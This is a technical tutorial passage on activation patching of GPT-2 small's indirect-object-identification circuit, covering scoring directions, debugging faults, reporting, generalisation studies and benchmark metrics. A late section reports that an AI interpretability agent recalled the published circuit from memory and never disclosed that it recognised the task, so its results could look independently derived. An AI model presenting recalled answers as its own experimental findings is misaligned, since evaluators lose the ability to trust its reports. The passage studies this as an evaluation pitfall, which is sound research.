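On IOI, the dataset settles the matter. With balanced swapped prompts and the logit difference, one direction is enough. With ABC prompts, a second sweep costs another 144 runs, and the combination of scores says more about a head than either score alone:

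| Denoising score | Noising score | Likely explanation | Expected example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strongly negative | The head carries the answer, and nothing replaces it | None among the known heads |
| High | Near 0 | The head carries the answer, but others can take over | Name movers |
| Near 0 | Strongly negative | The head works only with something that the ABC prompt removed | S-inhibition heads |
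| Near 0 | Near 0 | The head is irrelevant, or it is an idle backup | Backup name movers |

The examples are predictions from the known circuit. "Near 0" is also relative, because a name mover that other heads only partly compensate for should keep a modest noising score. Comparing heads 8.6 and 9.9 would be the clearest test. If the reasoning about ABC prompts is right, 9.9 should have the higher denoising score, and 8.6 should lose more of its apparent importance than 9.9 when the direction changes from noising to denoising.

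## Checking a result and judging how far it reaches

A patching experiment with a coding error usually still produces a heatmap. The table lists six mistakes that are easy to make on IOI. A *hook* is a function that the software calls when the computation reaches a chosen activation, and the *cache* holds the activations saved from an earlier run.

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned tokens | Scores other than 0 before the first altered token | Print both prompts as numbered tokens. A swapped pair should differ only at S2 |
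| Answer names taken from the corrupted prompt | Raw baselines with the wrong sign, or almost no gap between them | Check that the clean average is near 3.5 and the swapped average near −3.5 |
| A hook that never fires | Every score is exactly 0 | Patch the stream at S2 on entry to layer 0, which must score 1 |
| A cache overwritten in place | Scores depend on the order in which the cells run | Run the first cell again at the end and compare |
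| A near-zero denominator | A few enormous scores, and a mean far from the median | List the gap between clean and corrupted for each prompt |
| An unbalanced order of names | Scores change with the mix of prompts | Count the prompts in each order and score the two orders separately |

Taking the answer names from the corrupted prompt can leave no trace in the heatmap. If the code uses those names in all three runs on a swapped pair, every logit difference changes sign, and the signs cancel:

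*(−patched + corrupted) / (−clean + corrupted) = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

The scores are then correct and only the raw values look wrong. The scores become wrong when each run's logit difference is based on the answer to its own prompt. For the shops sentence, the clean run gives 3.337 and the corrupted run 3.202, so the gap is 0.135 instead of 6.539. A patch that moves the output by 1.42 towards "Mary" then scores −10.5 instead of 0.22. Over the notebook's eight prompts, the clean and corrupted averages are equal, so the code divides by zero.

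A hook may fail because its filter matches no activation, or because its function computes a replacement but doesn't return it. Counting calls to the function catches only the first mistake, so it is safer to run a patch whose score is known in advance, like those in the sweep.

The cache fault occurs when a hook passes the model the saved array itself instead of a copy, and a later step writes into that array. This makes the later cells of the grid wrong but leaves the first ones correct. Since most sweeps start at layer 0, the error can look like a real difference between early and late layers.

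Passing all six tests shows that the code does what the experimenter intended. Even then, a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model, and the detection threshold can keep a head off the list.

### The minimum report

A reader who has only a heatmap can't check any of this. The table lists the minimum that a report on one head should contain, using head 8.6 as the example. The two baselines for the swapped prompts come from the notebook, and the other results are invented.

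| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and its seven companions |
| Corrupted prompt | The same sentences with S2 replaced by the IO name |
| Raw averages | Clean 3.55, corrupted −3.55, patched −2.13 |
| Recovery score | 0.20 |
| Spread | Rise of 0.90, 1.20, 1.50 and 2.08 for the four pairs |
| Direction | Denoising |
| Hook point | Output of head 8.6 before the output weights, at END only |
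| Second corruption | New names at S1 and IO: clean 3.55, corrupted 0.10, patched 0.17, score 0.02 |

The hook point is the exact place in the model where an activation is patched. "The residual stream at layer 8" could mean the stream entering or leaving that layer, and two S-inhibition heads lie between those points.

The spread matters because even the sign of a score can depend on the sample. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find circuits. One team noticed that some connections between components had positive scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. The team resampled its training prompts many times, recomputed the scores, and dropped the connections whose sign was unstable. Its circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small were 0.02 from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.03 for circuits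 from the scoring methods it built on. The team also changed other steps, so the gain may not come from the resampling.

The same procedure, called bootstrapping, works for a single head. The experimenter draws as many pairs as the dataset holds, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results includes 0, the sign of the head's score is uncertain. Drawing whole pairs is best because the model's bias towards a name then still cancels. The notebook's four pairs allow only 35 different draws, too few for a useful interval.

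A report should also state whether the experimenter dropped prompts that the model got wrong. In one part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues exclude every example where the model fails on the original or the altered input. This makes the scores easier to interpret but limits them to cases where the model succeeds.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

Careful reporting shows what happened on one set of prompts. An experimenter can test whether the explanation holds elsewhere by using it to predict where the model should fail.

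Wang and colleagues tested a prediction based on their circuit. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when a prompt repeats both names. They added a short sentence about the recipient to the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", and used a similar sentence about John as a control.

| Prompts | Logit difference | S scores above IO |
|---|---|---|
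| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the mere presence of an extra sentence as the cause. The effect went in the predicted direction and was impressively large for an insertion of a few words. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

The result is also hard to explain with the simplest description of the circuit, that it rules out every repeated name. That procedure would rule out both names here and should do no better than chance, but GPT-2 small still prefers the right name in more than three-quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, but they didn't work out how the model chooses between them.

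### The same heads in a new format

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up that question. They wrote 200 prompts in each of three formats:

- **Base IOI** is the ordinary format, in which only the giver's name repeats.
- **DoubleIO** adds "Mary was happy" just before the part about the gift, so both names repeat.
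- **TripleIO** also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which brings the mentions of Mary to three.

They then compared the whole model with Wang and colleagues' circuit, running the circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with average activations.

| Format | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
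| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The model gets worse as Mary's name recurs, but the circuit doesn't. The TripleIO figure happens to match Wang and colleagues' 1.23, but their prompts had one inserted sentence, like DoubleIO, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the wording. Nainani and colleagues also write that the model predicts IO over S about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. That figure appears to be the logit difference converted into a probability between the two names, so it isn't comparable with the 23.4% above, which is a share of prompts.

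A circuit that outperforms its model by a factor of 2.6 is a poor account of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess performance to how they isolated the circuit. In the original circuit, S2 is the only token whose information reaches the duplicate token heads, because no other name repeats in ordinary IOI sentences. Running the circuit alone therefore cuts off information from the second "Mary". The duplicate token heads can then detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit always avoids "John", as it should. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking".

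The effect is visible in the attention patterns. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6 each split their attention about equally between the two repetitions. In the isolated circuit, all four attend more to the repetition of "John", head 8.6 by more than two to one. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to S2 in both cases, which may be how the full model still gets most of these sentences right.

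A similar artefact can arise in ordinary patching. An experimenter who patches only S2 and END because those positions mattered on the shops sentence has already assumed that no other position carries a repeated name.

#### How much of the circuit survives

Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that fit the new formats. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" took 10 extra connections, and restoring those from the third "Mary" took 10 more.

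| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Connections shared with the base circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Share of the model's logit difference | 90% | 77% | 79% |

They conclude that the circuit generalises by reusing all of its parts. Some of that overlap follows from the method, because they started from the old circuit and only added to it. Their separate path-patching search is better evidence because it covered every head in the model. It found no new name movers, and the four known S-inhibition heads again had the largest effect on the name movers' queries. The extended circuits account for less of the model's behaviour than the original circuit did on its own format, so some of the behaviour on the longer sentences remains unexplained.

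The reused heads help the model when they carry information about the repetition of "John" and hurt it when they carry information about the repetition of "Mary". A sweep that patches a head at all positions at once would add these effects together, and an important head could appear to have almost no effect on the score, so patching each position separately is essential on these formats.

The logit difference also depends on the order of the names. On DoubleIO, it was 2.83 when the recipient came first in the sentence and 1.20 when the subject did. One cause may be previous token head 2.2, whose attention from the word after a name back to that name averaged about 0.57 for the first name and 0.27 for the second. Someone who tested only sentences like the shops prompt, where the subject, John, comes first, would underestimate the model's performance.

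Both studies changed the prompt format by mentioning Mary again, and both used only GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly influence the logits, but not all of these attend to the two names. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues published a 14-head IOI circuit for Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2 small. It has name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads at different locations than in GPT-2 small, no duplicate token heads, and one head that lowers the logit of the wrong name. The circuit's general structure seems to carry over between models better than its details do, and a head number identifies a particular head only within one model.

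### How the MIB benchmark scores IOI

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests a narrower kind of generality. They pair each sentence with its corrupted versions in advance, so that everyone who submits a circuit uses the same pairs. Some corruptions keep the right answer and others change it. A private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This catches a circuit that works only for particular words, but it doesn't test whether the circuit works on a new format.

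For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and compute a recovery score for each. The distance from the full model's behaviour is the area between these scores and 1 as the circuit grows:

*distance = ∫ |1 − score(k)| dk, where k is the proportion of connections kept*

This gives large circuits most of the weight, since half of the range of *k* lies above 0.5. Random circuits have a distance of 0.75, the same as circuits that recover nothing until they contain half of the connections and then improve linearly. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards would have a distance of only 0.015. A distance of 0.02 therefore does not show whether a small circuit, of the kind a person could describe, reproduces the behaviour.

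A low distance also doesn't prove that the circuit contains the right connections. To test how well methods find those connections, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. They measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random rankings scored 0.44 and the best method scored 0.81. Patching one connection at a time, which had produced the best circuit for GPT-2 small, scored 0.28. The smaller number of examples may again partly explain this low score, and a model trained to use a specified circuit may not resemble GPT-2.

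Results on GPT-2 small are now of little use for comparing methods. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, every submission had a distance of 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI with that model. One submission, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, where random circuits had a distance of 0.72.

### When the answer is already published

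A student who reports heads 9.9, 8.6 and 5.5 may have found them by experiment or may have read the table in Wang and colleagues' paper. The same is true of an AI system, whose training data may include the paper.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* while testing an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave the agent 20 prompts for a task and the list of heads in the task's published circuit. The agent had to work out what each head did, using attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched. The agent appeared competitive with human analyses across six circuits, but a simpler system that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well.

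Haklay and colleagues then asked both models to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without web access or experiments. Both did.

- **Claude Opus 4.1** placed all 16 of the name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the right classes. It also listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads, although the first isn't in the circuit and the second is a previous token head.
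- **GPT-5** named ten heads. Seven were in the right class. It called duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 previous token heads, and it listed 7.6, which isn't in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head. It also described head 10.7 as lowering the logit of the subject's name, when the head lowers the logit of the right answer.

An experiment would expose some of these errors. If GPT-5's account of head 10.7 were right, the head would have a positive score on swapped prompts, but its measured score is negative. GPT-5 also left out head 8.6, one of the few that stand out in that sweep. Both models date from 2025, however, and newer ones may recite the circuit without mistakes.

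The signs of recall were easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's vocabulary, though one from the simpler system used the term "name mover" for head 9.9. The explanations were also imperfect, so a reader might think Claude had worked them out independently.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies of those results to separate memory from reasoning. Shuffling should not affect a system that only recites from memory. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part exceeded 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the systems must have relied on the evidence to some extent. The stable accuracy below 70% is ambiguous because a system could be falling back on memory or finding the pattern through the noise.

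Leaving the task unnamed doesn't solve the problem either. Claude said it didn't know the published work on a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it often guessed a mechanism broadly like the one in the paper.

#### Tasks that recall can't complete

Listing the right heads is therefore weak evidence that someone ran or understood an experiment. The raw values and their spread are better evidence, because nobody has published them for a new set of sentences. A prediction of the heatmap for an unfamiliar corruption, written down before the run, is better still.

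One such task uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, Alice was happy. John gave the bag to" and a corrupted prompt that replaces "Alice" with "Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but the corrupted prompt repeats both names, so its logit difference should be lower. The altered token is at position 10, S2 moves to position 14, and END moves to position 18. The predictions below are for denoising.

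| Patch | Predicted score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at positions 0 to 9 | Exactly 0 | The prompts are identical up to there |
| The stream at position 10, entering layer 0 | Exactly 1 | The patch restores the only altered token |
| Heads 3.0 and 5.5 at position 10 | Positive | They report the repetition of "Mary" only in the corrupted run |
| Head 8.6 at END | Positive, and larger than for 7.3 or 7.9 | It divides its attention between the two repeated names, while the others keep to S2 |

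The first two rows follow from the architecture, so a result that contradicts them means there is a fault in the code. The last two are inferences from Nainani and colleagues' attention measurements and could be wrong. The gap between the baselines will probably be only 1 to 2.5 logits, compared with about 7 for swapped prompts, so the task needs many sentences.

Someone who knew only the circuit would predict some of these results wrongly. Previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 are part of the circuit and act after the first mention of a name, but in this experiment they must score exactly 0 there.

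An assessor can learn more from wrong forecasts than from correct ones. Someone who forecasts the wrong result for head 8.6, then inspects its attention and runs another patch to explain what happened, gives good evidence of understanding. A capable model could also work out the signs in the table without running the experiment, so the forecast should include rough sizes and an order of importance. Even then, an assessor can't tell from the forecast who did the reasoning.

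For models with no published circuit, Haklay and colleagues propose checking a grouping of heads by exchanging weights between heads in the model. If two heads do the same job, the exchange should hardly change the output. They exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it copies, and used the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads. In a good grouping, distances are shorter within groups than between them.

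On IOI, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. Agent groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with Wang and colleagues' classes, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but on the Pythia circuit for the same task that correlation was only 0.03. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and on this evidence it can't yet replace experiments on the individual heads.
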